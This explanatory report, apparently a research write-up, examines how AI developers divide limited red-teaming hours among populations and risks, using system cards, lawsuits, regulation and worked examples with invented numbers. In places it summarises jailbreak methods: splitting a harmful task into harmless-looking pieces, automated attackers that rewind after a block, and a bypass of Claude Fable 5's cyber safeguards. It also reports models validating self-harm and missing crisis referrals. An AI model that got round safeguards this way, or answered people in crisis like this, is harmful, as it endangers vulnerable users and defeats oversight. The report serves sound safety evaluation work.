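# How to divide a limited red-teaming budget among user populations and risks

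## What does a red-teaming budget buy, and what must it be divided among?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, to find the failures before others do. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it before they release a model and usually continue afterwards. Their users include schoolchildren, doctors, programmers, fraudsters and people who write in languages that none of the testers can read. No company has enough testers to test every risk for every group, so it has to decide how to divide their hours. The groups differ in size, how often they run into problems, how badly those problems can hurt them, and whether anyone is trying to cause them.

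*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. Computer security later used the term for teams that imitate an attacker, and AI developers borrowed it from that field. Many people now use it more loosely, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, to mean any group of testers who try to "break" a model by getting unwanted outputs from it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users who cause failures by accident, as well as attackers.

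### Testing by people and by machines

In manual red-teaming, a tester learns what the model is not supposed to do, then tries one prompt after another, changing approach whenever the model refuses. The choice of testers affects which failures are found. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six early exercises. Some used hand-picked specialists, who had few limits on their time and explored their subjects in detail. Others used crowds, recruited online or at live events, who worked against the clock. Some testers with short slots kept returning to the same kind of failure because it was easy to produce, so the harder risks may not have been tested at all. Red-teaming can also take the form of a public contest, in which participants compete to invent new attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* is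 a US government account of one such contest.

The automated version replaces the tester with another language model. In Petri, a widely used tool described in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), an auditor model converses with the target model and a judge model assesses the result. In many attack programs, the attacker also uses the judge's score to rewrite its prompt repeatedly. People and programs often work together. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked a chatbot for dangerous information in various ways and, when it declined, used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts.

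Both versions differ from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method. Benchmarks make it easy to compare many models, and rerunning one costs little more than the computing. But a benchmark covers only the harms its makers had already thought of. Red teaming takes far more human effort, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, but it can find kinds of harm that nobody had listed, or harms that arise only where a particular product is in use. Those findings can then go into the next benchmark.

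### What runs short

Expert time is the obvious constraint, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses it to compare two models released six months apart. On each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting that gets round the model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests, here about biological weapons. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. A later comparison by FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures the difficulty in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models, and two of the four withstood every attack. So an hour of expert time may reveal several failures in a poorly defended model and none in a well-defended one.

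Queries to the model are cheap by comparison. The two automated runs in *AutoRISE* (2026) cost about $116 together and took some 15 hours. Judging the answers accounted for 54 to 72 per cent of the cost, depending on the run, because three judge models scored every answer. Judging limits the budget more when people must do it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI judges good enough for simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team had to call in specialists.

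Someone then has to fix what the testers found. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams build the fixes. Assigning engineers to safeguards takes them away from other work. In the month before it launched its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on protection against misuse in cyberattacks by moving staff from other teams (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

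The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for the makers of the most advanced models, asks developers to give their evaluation teams adequate time, computing, staff and engineering support. It suggests at least 20 working days for most risks and methods. More of one resource can't always make up for a shortage of another. For example, another million queries won't help a team whose reviewers already have a month's backlog.

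### Finding, measuring and checking

Even within a single risk, red-teaming hours must be split among three jobs. One is finding failures. A single harmful answer proves that the model can give it, so a team looking for failures does best to search widely, follow hunches and leave a weakness after demonstrating it once. CSET stresses that red teaming can show that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

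Measuring how often a failure occurs calls for nearly the opposite approach. The team has to stay with one weakness and run many trials that resemble real use. Anthropic has built separate tools for the two jobs. Petri explores, while Bloom takes a behaviour that the researcher has already named, writes many scenarios around it and counts how often it appears. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced the tool in *Bloom*, and for their published comparisons they ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a failure. To check the judge, they also scored 40 conversations by hand, and the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ones.

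Measuring rare failures takes many trials. If a hundred trials produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, since a model that fails 3 per cent of the time will show no failures in a hundred trials about one time in twenty. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Testers also have to define what the rate measures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published attack success rates do not support the comparisons people draw from them, because studies differ in which harmful requests they try, what they count as success and how they combine the results of multiple attempts. Testers who sample fifty answers to each prompt and keep the worst will report a higher rate than testers who take the first answer, even if the model is the same. This matters for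 dividing a budget because a success rate from clever attacks is weak evidence of how often a worried parent will get a dangerous answer to a plain question.

The remaining job is to check the repairs. Majumdar and colleagues say that a developer must track what its testers find, rank it, fix it and verify that the fixes cause no new problems, and that without this the exercise is only a performance. The Fable 5 episode of June 2026 shows what this involves. Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Government researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers than before, which a team would have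 missed if it had only rerun the original attack.

Testing reduces harm only when the problems it finds are repaired and the repairs work, so checking the repairs should not be an afterthought.

### The unit of division: the test area

This report divides a developer's red-teaming hours among test areas, each pairing one population with one risk, such as teenagers and self-harm. Dividing the hours only by risk or only by population would miss how the same risk takes a different form for different people.

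Someone has to list the areas to be tested, and the list matters as much as the split because an area left off it will most likely get no hours. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 works on red teaming, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own subcategories, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. The paper concludes that the designers of an exercise decide the range of risks it covers, rather than the testers discovering it.

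Four properties describe a test area:

- Size is the number of people whom the failure could hurt.
- Exposure is how often they meet the situation in which the model could harm them.
- Severity is how bad the harm is for the person who suffers it.
- Attacker interest is how strongly someone wants to cause the failure on purpose, and how able they are to do it.

The European Commission lists similar considerations as possible sources of risk, including the number of end-users, the vulnerability of the setting, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors.

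The first three combine with the model's failure rate into expected harm:

expected harm = number of people × exposure × failure rate × severity

Suppose a million teenagers each turn to a chatbot in a crisis twice a year, the model answers dangerously once in a thousand such conversations, and each dangerous answer does on average 0.1 units of harm. The expected harm is 1,000,000 × 2 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 200 units a year. Of these four numbers, red teaming and repair can lower only the failure rate. The other three depend on who the people are and what they are doing.

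Attacker interest is not a separate term in the formula, but it can change two of the terms. An attacker seeks out the dangerous situation, which raises exposure, and he can keep trying until the model fails, so the relevant failure rate is the rate under persistent attack. The difficulty of the attack also matters. Two of the criteria Anthropic proposes for grading jailbreaks are how much work it takes to turn one into a real attack and how easily an outsider can obtain it.

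It also matters whether the harm falls on the user or on someone else. In one exercise described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, testers posed as users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and another who spoke of self-harm. In that case, a bad answer hurts the user. In another exercise, the team connected a language model to speech software and built an automated system for talking people into scams. The user of such a system is the scammer, and the victim may never have used a chatbot. For harms of this second kind, the size of the area is the number of possible victims, and a count of the developer's own customers would miss most of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone extracts it deliberately. That seems right for content that hurts its reader, but wrong for working attack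 code, which is more dangerous in the hands of someone who went looking for it.

### A thousand hours and four areas

As an example, an imaginary developer has 1,000 hours to divide among four test areas. All the numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real risk. The units of harm are arbitrary but mean the same thing in every row.

| Test area | People who could be hurt | Yearly harm before testing | Harm per million people | Yearly harm after 250 hours |
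| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Everyday health questions | 100 million adults | 400 | 4 | 115 |
| B. Teenagers in crisis | 1 million | 200 | 200 | 57 |
| C. Speakers of a small language | 100,000 | 50 | 500 | 14 |
| D. Help with cyberattacks | 200 million possible victims | 400 | 2 | 115 |
| Total | | 1,050 | | 301 |

An hour here stands for an hour of testing together with the reviewing, repair and checking that go with it. After h hours in an area, the harm that remains is

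starting harm × e^(−0.005h)

so about 139 hours halve the harm, and another 139 halve what is left. Early hours achieve more than late ones, as one would expect if testers come across the easy failures first.

The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that every area progresses at the same rate, although a team that has to hire reviewers for a small language will probably start more slowly. The second is that work in one area does nothing for the others. AISI found some support for the second assumption: certain safeguards cover only one category of misuse and leave the rest much easier to attack. But when Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, even though the models had learned them in a later training stage that used only English. It was still unclear whether refusals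 would carry over to a language with far less available text, like the one in area C.

The obvious starting point is to give each of the four areas 250 hours. Since e^(−1.25) is about 0.287, about 29 per cent of the harm in each area remains, and the total falls from 1,050 units to about 301.

Every area has had the same hours and the same proportional cut in harm, but the results are uneven. At 250 hours each, one more hour on health questions (A) would prevent about 0.57 units of harm a year, compared with only 0.07 for the small language (C), which is a reason to move hours from C to A. But speakers of that language still bear 143 units of harm per million people, compared with about one per million for adults with health questions, and that is a reason to move hours the other way. Would another split of the thousand hours be better, and for whom?

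## How do developers divide their testing today, and what shapes the split?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its total testing budget or how that budget is divided. The best public evidence is in system cards, the reports that AI companies release with a new model to describe how they tested it. These reports include figures on testing effort for some risks and results for others, but rarely both for the same risk.

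### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has the most complete recent figures. The two names refer to the same model. Fable has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions that followed in November.

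Three outside organisations tested Fable 5.1's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. It averaged nearly 90 requests an hour, so many were probably sent by programs rather than typed by a person. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one was permitted work to repair a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into pieces that each looked harmless. Six of those sessions produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

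Another firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, the third, used an automated attacker to try 200 questions, half of them harmful and half "dual-use", meaning useful for both attack and defence. It got useful information on two. Anthropic also has its own automated attacker, which can call the model up to 400 times and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards block it.

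Biology testing also takes a lot of expert time. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of two trials from the November system card. In each trial, 16 participants had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model's help. If all of them used the full time, each trial took 256 person-hours, more than three times what Trajectory Labs spent. The trials measured what the model could help someone do, not whether its safeguards hold. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have led it to place the model in a higher risk class. Without knowing that, it is hard to judge how much testing to budget for the decision.

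For most other harms, Anthropic relies on tests it runs itself. The broadest sends the model single requests in 16 policy areas, including illegal substances and targeted violence, and in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. All seven have many millions of speakers, so this test would not cover an area like C in the invented example, the speakers of a small language.

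Testing longer conversations takes more preparation. Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation counts as appropriate only if the tested model behaves well throughout. The results depend heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model before each conversation. Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, includes safety instructions in its prompt. Other companies that build on the model through its programming interface (API) write their own prompts or use none.

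| Share of harmless or appropriate responses, Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | On claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 16 policy areas, single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Disordered eating, single requests | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Child safety, single requests | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, longer conversations | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single requests | 99.30% | 100% |
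| Suicide and self-harm, longer conversations | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

Neither column includes the live filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production, so real users may fare better than these numbers suggest.

The two rows on suicide and self-harm show how much the choice of test can affect the way a developer divides its budget. A developer that ran only single requests would see a failure rate of 0.7 per cent and might well assign its testers to other risks. In longer conversations without a system prompt, the same model fell short in 40 per cent of cases. Anthropic's experts found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief, even while discouraging the user and pointing to human support.

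Anthropic warns against comparing scores across risk areas, because it grades each area by its own rubric. A response that barely fails under one rubric may be much less dangerous than one that fails under another. The scores of 60 and 84 therefore don't show that suicide and self-harm deserve more hours than child safety. If the margins are narrow enough, a developer can use the scores to tell whether a model has improved in one area, but not to decide how to divide hours between areas, because the scores don't measure harm in a common unit.

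The difference between the two columns also matters for who bears the risk. In June, Anthropic reported that the Fable 5 models' responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects, and that new instructions on claude.ai largely fixed the problem. It used the same approach in September. Changing a system prompt is a quick and easy fix, but it protects only the people who use that product. People who use the same model through another company's app depend on that company's system prompt, and Anthropic can only encourage the company to add comparable safeguards.

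"Child safety" can also mean different things. Claude.ai is for adults only, and much of Anthropic's child-safety testing concerns people who might use the model to harm children, for example by asking how grooming works while claiming to do research. The child in those tests is a possible victim rather than a user. Testing how the model responds to a teenager who asks for help is a separate area, although a company could easily label both "child safety".

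### OpenAI's tests

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) has a section on users under 18 with six categories of test. OpenAI reports that the model applied age-appropriate limits more consistently than before. Under-18s are the only user group with their own entry among the card's model-safety tests. The other entries cover kinds of request or task.

Many of the tests come from actual use. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from conversations that represent the hard cases in its production data, because newer models did too well on its older tests for those to measure progress. Choosing tests this way takes some account of exposure. If teenagers keep raising a subject in a way the model handles badly, the subject may enter the test set even if no tester had thought of it.

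OpenAI warns that scores on these benchmarks are not real-world failure rates, and treating them as such could badly distort a budget. In the invented example, a failure rate of one in a thousand gave 200 units of yearly harm for teenagers in crisis (area B). If the same model failed one in ten of a set of deliberately hard cases, and someone put that rate into the formula, the result would be 20,000 units. Area B would then take the whole budget because the developer had chosen hard test cases.

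Outside testers have examined both companies' models on mental health. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model versions that used more than 50,000 simulated conversations, or about 650 per version. The simulated users were in crisis, with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information on how real users talk to their chatbots in such situations, which made the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as creative writing and role-play about suicide.

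In October, Common Sense Media, a child safety group, reached a less favourable verdict. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group found failures in five key areas of the service OpenAI had launched for teenagers in August. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding of progress, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still be unsafe. Only the group tested whether the service is good enough for a teenager to use.

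### What the published figures leave out

Readers can't work out the budget split from this information because the measurements don't convert into one another. Trajectory Labs' effort is reported in hours and requests, the biology trials in numbers of participants, and the mental-health tests in percentages with margins of error. The companies also don't publish how much staff time went into reviewing results or fixing faults, or which test areas they considered and left out.

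Page counts roughly show what the companies choose to write about. Anthropic's September card has 49 pages on alignment (whether the model pursues aims its makers did not intend) and 14 on cybersecurity. Child safety and mental health together take up about six, compared with 27 for the welfare of the model itself. OpenAI's September card has about 23 pages on alignment and about two on under-18s. Page counts are poor evidence of the hours spent on testing, though, because a company can report 50,000 automated conversations in one small table, while a single odd incident may take several pages to explain.

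Developers mostly organise their testing by risk and leave the user population implicit. They seem to do this in practice as well as in what they publish. In an interview study from February 2026, practitioners often left the question "risk for whom?" unaddressed. A list of risks can look complete without specifying who is at risk. For example, any sensible list will include "dangerous medical advice", but a test that covers only fluent English speakers who describe their symptoms clearly leaves out many of the people who might receive such advice.

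Microsoft's red team takes a different approach because it tests products as well as models. By late 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The first lesson Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from this work is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it before choosing attacks. The same language model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patients' records in another, where a mistake could hurt a patient who never saw the prompt. Starting from the product makes it harder to overlook the affected population, at least when the product has a definite purpose. It helps less with a general chatbot, which people use for many purposes. Bullwinkel and colleagues also give no formula for dividing hours among products. In July 2026 Microsoft added an External Red Team Alliance to bring in outside testers, which increases the hours available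 but doesn't settle how to divide them.

### What the law requires

Developers divide their testing partly in response to legal pressure, which differs a good deal between catastrophic risks and risks to particular groups of users.

The European Commission's code for makers of the most advanced models names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. There is some direct evidence that such rules affect who tests what. Anthropic engages external evaluators as part of the compliance framework it wrote for the European code and a Californian law on advanced models, and it uses their input to assess systemic risks and decide on launches. The system card that reports this describes only in-house tests in its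 sections on child safety and mental health.

The code only partly explains how developers divide their testing. In 2023, two years before the code, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies on catastrophic risk that covered most of its four risks, so the regulators partly wrote down what the companies were already doing. The companies' lists still differ a little from Europe's. The severe risks tracked in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

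California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to sixty deaths in sixty separate conversations, they would not meet this definition, because each would be a separate incident. A developer that divided its testing hours by this definition would give none to areas A, B and C of the example, however large their yearly harm.

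Under Article 9(9) of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, where appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most such systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses such as marking exams and screening job applicants. A general chatbot usually falls outside it, even if millions of teenagers use it. The duty to consider these groups also doesn't specify how many hours a provider should spend on each one.

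California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, is much closer to area B. Since January 2026, it has applied to chatbots that can sustain something like a personal relationship with the user. Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. Operators who know that a user is a minor must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

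This gives companies a strong reason to test for suicide and self-harm, but the law requires procedures and counts of referrals and sets no standard for how often a model may fail. Only testing can show whether a high number of referrals means that the chatbot recognises crises well, that it has many users in crisis, or that it shows a helpline number to anyone who mentions feeling sad.

### Lawsuits and an export order

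Lawsuits have probably shifted more testing effort than statutes have, though the evidence is mostly timing. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described an update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI had already said when it launched GPT-5, some weeks before the parents sued, that it was working on better mental-health benchmarks, so the suit may have added people and urgency to work already under way.

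The pattern continued in 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) proposed measures against child sexual exploitation, with input from the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah. In August the company launched ChatGPT for Teens. It automatically places anyone it estimates to be under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from early October, list a test called MentalHealthBench that was not among the tests for GPT-6 Astra a month earlier.

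A week later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages. Whatever the courts decide, the complaints publicly identify areas to test, and a company in OpenAI's position would want test results for each.

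For cyberattacks, the pressure came from the federal government and worked much faster. After Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Losing its best products for almost three weeks over a single jailbreak is a heavier penalty for a developer than most fines. Other developers who saw this would have good commercial reasons to keep testing their cyber safeguards even when more testing would prevent little further harm.

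It is hard to tell whether Anthropic did so. It had already moved staff to cyber safeguards before the launch of Fable 5, so the order can't explain that decision. Anthropic says it accepts that Fable 5.1's filters will block some harmless work because the model is more capable of cyberattacks. It also now lets all users of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, though still not in compiled programs, because defenders have access to source code more often than attackers do. If Amazon's technique had mainly uncovered vulnerabilities in source code, the government's order put heavy pressure on Anthropic over a kind of help it was offering to all users three months later.

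### Harm or visibility?

These pressures partly reflect actual harm. People sue over deaths because deaths are grave, and governments worry about cyberattacks because a successful one can shut down a hospital. In the example, a teenager in crisis bears fifty times as much harm as an adult with health questions, so attention to area B is reasonable. Outsiders also supply information that a developer lacks. A family's complaint may include a months-long conversation that no simulated user would have produced, and a company that dismissed the complaint as publicity would lose good evidence.

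But an injury creates pressure only if someone notices it and connects it to the model, there is a record of it, and the victim or a relative can complain to somebody with power over the developer. A suicide after weeks of recorded conversation is more likely to meet these conditions than a diabetic's slightly wrong dose of insulin, which the patient may never trace to a chatbot. Harm that is mild for each person and spread over a hundred million people is especially easy to miss. The attorneys general do mention dangerous medical advice, so area A gets some attention, but their complaints will naturally feature the worst cases. Injuries to speakers of a small language may meet none of the conditions, particularly if the developer has no office in their country and no reviewer who could read the complaint.

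Developers' testing therefore seems to reflect severity for the individual fairly well, along with attacker interest, at least in cybersecurity and biology. It reflects population size and exposure poorly. This judgement is based on public documents, and internal budgets might reflect these factors better.

Suppose the invented developer divides its 1,000 hours according to its lawyers' advice and the news, giving 500 to cyberattacks, 400 to teenagers in crisis, 100 to everyday health questions and none to the small language. The table compares this with the equal split and with a milder version that moves 100 hours from cyberattacks back to health questions.

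| Harm left per year | Equal split (250 hours each) | Following pressure (A 100, B 400, C 0, D 500) | Milder version (A 200, B 400, C 0, D 400) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Everyday health questions | 115 | 243 | 147 |
| B. Teenagers in crisis | 57 | 27 | 27 |
| C. Speakers of a small language | 14 | 50 | 50 |
| D. Help with cyberattacks | 115 | 33 | 54 |
| Total | 301 | 353 | 278 |

Following public pressure leaves 17 per cent more harm than dividing the hours equally, but the milder version leaves less harm than the equal split. Public pressure is therefore not always a bad guide to reducing total harm. The extra harm in the first case comes mainly from giving too few hours to a large area that few people complain about. Teenagers gain under both versions, while speakers of the small language lose because they get no hours.

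## How can a developer estimate who is exposed and how badly they could be hurt?

Unlike the invented developer, a real one has to estimate the yearly harm in each area by multiplying the number of people, their exposure, the model's failure rate and the severity of the harm. Each number comes from a different source and is prone to different errors. If any one of them is ten times too low, the estimate of harm will be too.

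### Turning percentages into people

Only the company that runs a chatbot can see what its users write, so outsiders depend on what it publishes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of ChatGPT's weekly users who showed signs of three kinds of trouble, but did not give the number of users. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Press.pl's *OpenAI* reports that the company has since put the figure at about 1.2 billion.

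| Signs in one week's conversations | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users and the same share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

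The last column is a projection that assumes the shares have stayed the same, which they may not have. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its definitions and users changed. The rows also overlap, because one person can show more than one kind of sign, so adding them would count some people twice.

Most of these people would have been in trouble even without a chatbot. The figures measure exposure, not how often ChatGPT answered badly.

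Weekly figures are also hard to convert into yearly ones. If the same 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning every week, each of them has 52 dangerous weeks a year. If they are different people each week, 62 million people have one dangerous week each. The total expected harm is the same in both cases, but the risk to each person differs by a factor of 52. A developer needs to know which case is closer to the truth if it wants to protect the people at greatest risk, but not if it only wants to reduce the total harm.

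Rare conditions are hard to count even with full access to the conversations. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches nearly all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag about 1,700 people per million, roughly 1,000 of them by mistake, so the estimate will be more than twice the true number. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in trouble. OpenAI describes this trade-off and says it has to accept some false alarms. Having people read a random sample would avoid the classifier's errors, but only about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a reviewer would have to read about a million messages to find a hundred.

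### Which users are teenagers?

To estimate the size of area B, teenagers in crisis, a developer first has to know which of its users are teenagers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) excludes under-18s from its public usage data. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week. If they showed explicit signs of suicidal planning as often as users in general did in 2025, that would be 150,000 teenagers a week. Nobody has published the rate for teenagers, and it could easily be twice as high or half as high.

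Since January 2026 OpenAI has used a model to guess which accounts belong to minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model uses, including the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use over time. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections. An adult who is wrongly given these protections can have them removed by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

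The model makes mistakes in both directions. According to The Decoder, it classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults, which would be 12 million of the 100 million. On the assumption above, some 18,000 teenagers a week would be talking about suicide to a service that took them for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, adults stuck in teen mode. That one sounds like a mere nuisance, but it distorts the estimates too. If the model mistook just 3 per cent of a billion adults for teenagers, 30 million adults would join the 88 million minors it had classed correctly, and a quarter of the "teenagers" in the company's data would be grown-ups. (The 3 per cent is invented. OpenAI hasn't published the real rate.)

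Common Sense Media tested the system from outside by registering accounts as 19-year-olds and then writing like young adolescents for seven days, with about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as locker combinations and middle-school homework. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, found that none of the accounts moved to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Because the accounts were new and the model relies partly on long-term patterns, the test is good evidence about a child's first week with a false birth date but weaker evidence about the first year.

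Averages can also hide the users who matter most. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). But if 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT, even 1 per cent of them would be a million people. Since models tend to do worse in long conversations, a developer that multiplied the average time by the average failure rate would probably underestimate the harm.

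### Failure rates for teenagers and people in crisis

Developers have to run tests to get a failure rate, and the rate for one population may not predict the rate for another well. The same Common Sense assessment is the most detailed public test of how a chatbot treats minors. The group ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched in August and half after. It ran the 390 mental-health prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that the chatbot should answer 201 of these with a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical service.

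| ChatGPT's response to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a crisis resource of any kind | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

With 201 prompts, chance alone can move a rate by several points, so it may explain the drop from 77 to 74 per cent. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in hotlines, but the teenage settings may not be the cause either, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, as Common Sense Media acknowledges. The averages also hide large differences between conditions. After the launch, ChatGPT named a hotline in 77 per cent of responses about suicide and self-harm but only 3 per cent of those about depression.

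The rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating, so a developer that counted only harmful instructions would find few failures, while one that also counted missing referrals would find failures in 26 per cent of cases. Both definitions are reasonable, but a missing referral does less harm on average than a set of instructions. Multiplying the 26 per cent by the harm done by instructions would greatly inflate the estimate for area B, so a developer should give each kind of failure its own severity.

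A more serious gap for dividing a budget is that the testers didn't try the mental-health prompts on adult accounts. The assessment shows how often ChatGPT fails a 13-year-old, but not whether it fails a 40-year-old less often. The testers did compare accounts aged 13 and 17 and detected no difference in how ChatGPT treated them.

A crisis usually unfolds over many messages, so the group also ran timed conversations, lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Testers played four teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. The danger was explicit from the first few exchanges. ChatGPT is supposed to alert the parent in such cases, but no parent account received an alert.

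OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Common Sense Media tested some accounts that had been linked for longer than that and some that hadn't, but doesn't say how many of each. If ten had been linked for long enough and none produced an alert, a system that sends an alert in one case out of four would still produce that result about 6 per cent of the time. The test is good evidence that alerts are unreliable in a first crisis, but it gives very little idea of how often they work.

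In its 2025 post, OpenAI reported over 95 per cent reliability in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI measured whether ChatGPT's own replies stayed safe, while the later timed test measured whether a separate system told a parent, so the results don't contradict each other. Anthropic used a third standard for the 60 per cent it reported in its September system card for long conversations about suicide and self-harm. To compare populations, a developer has to run the same test on each.

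### Failure rates in smaller languages

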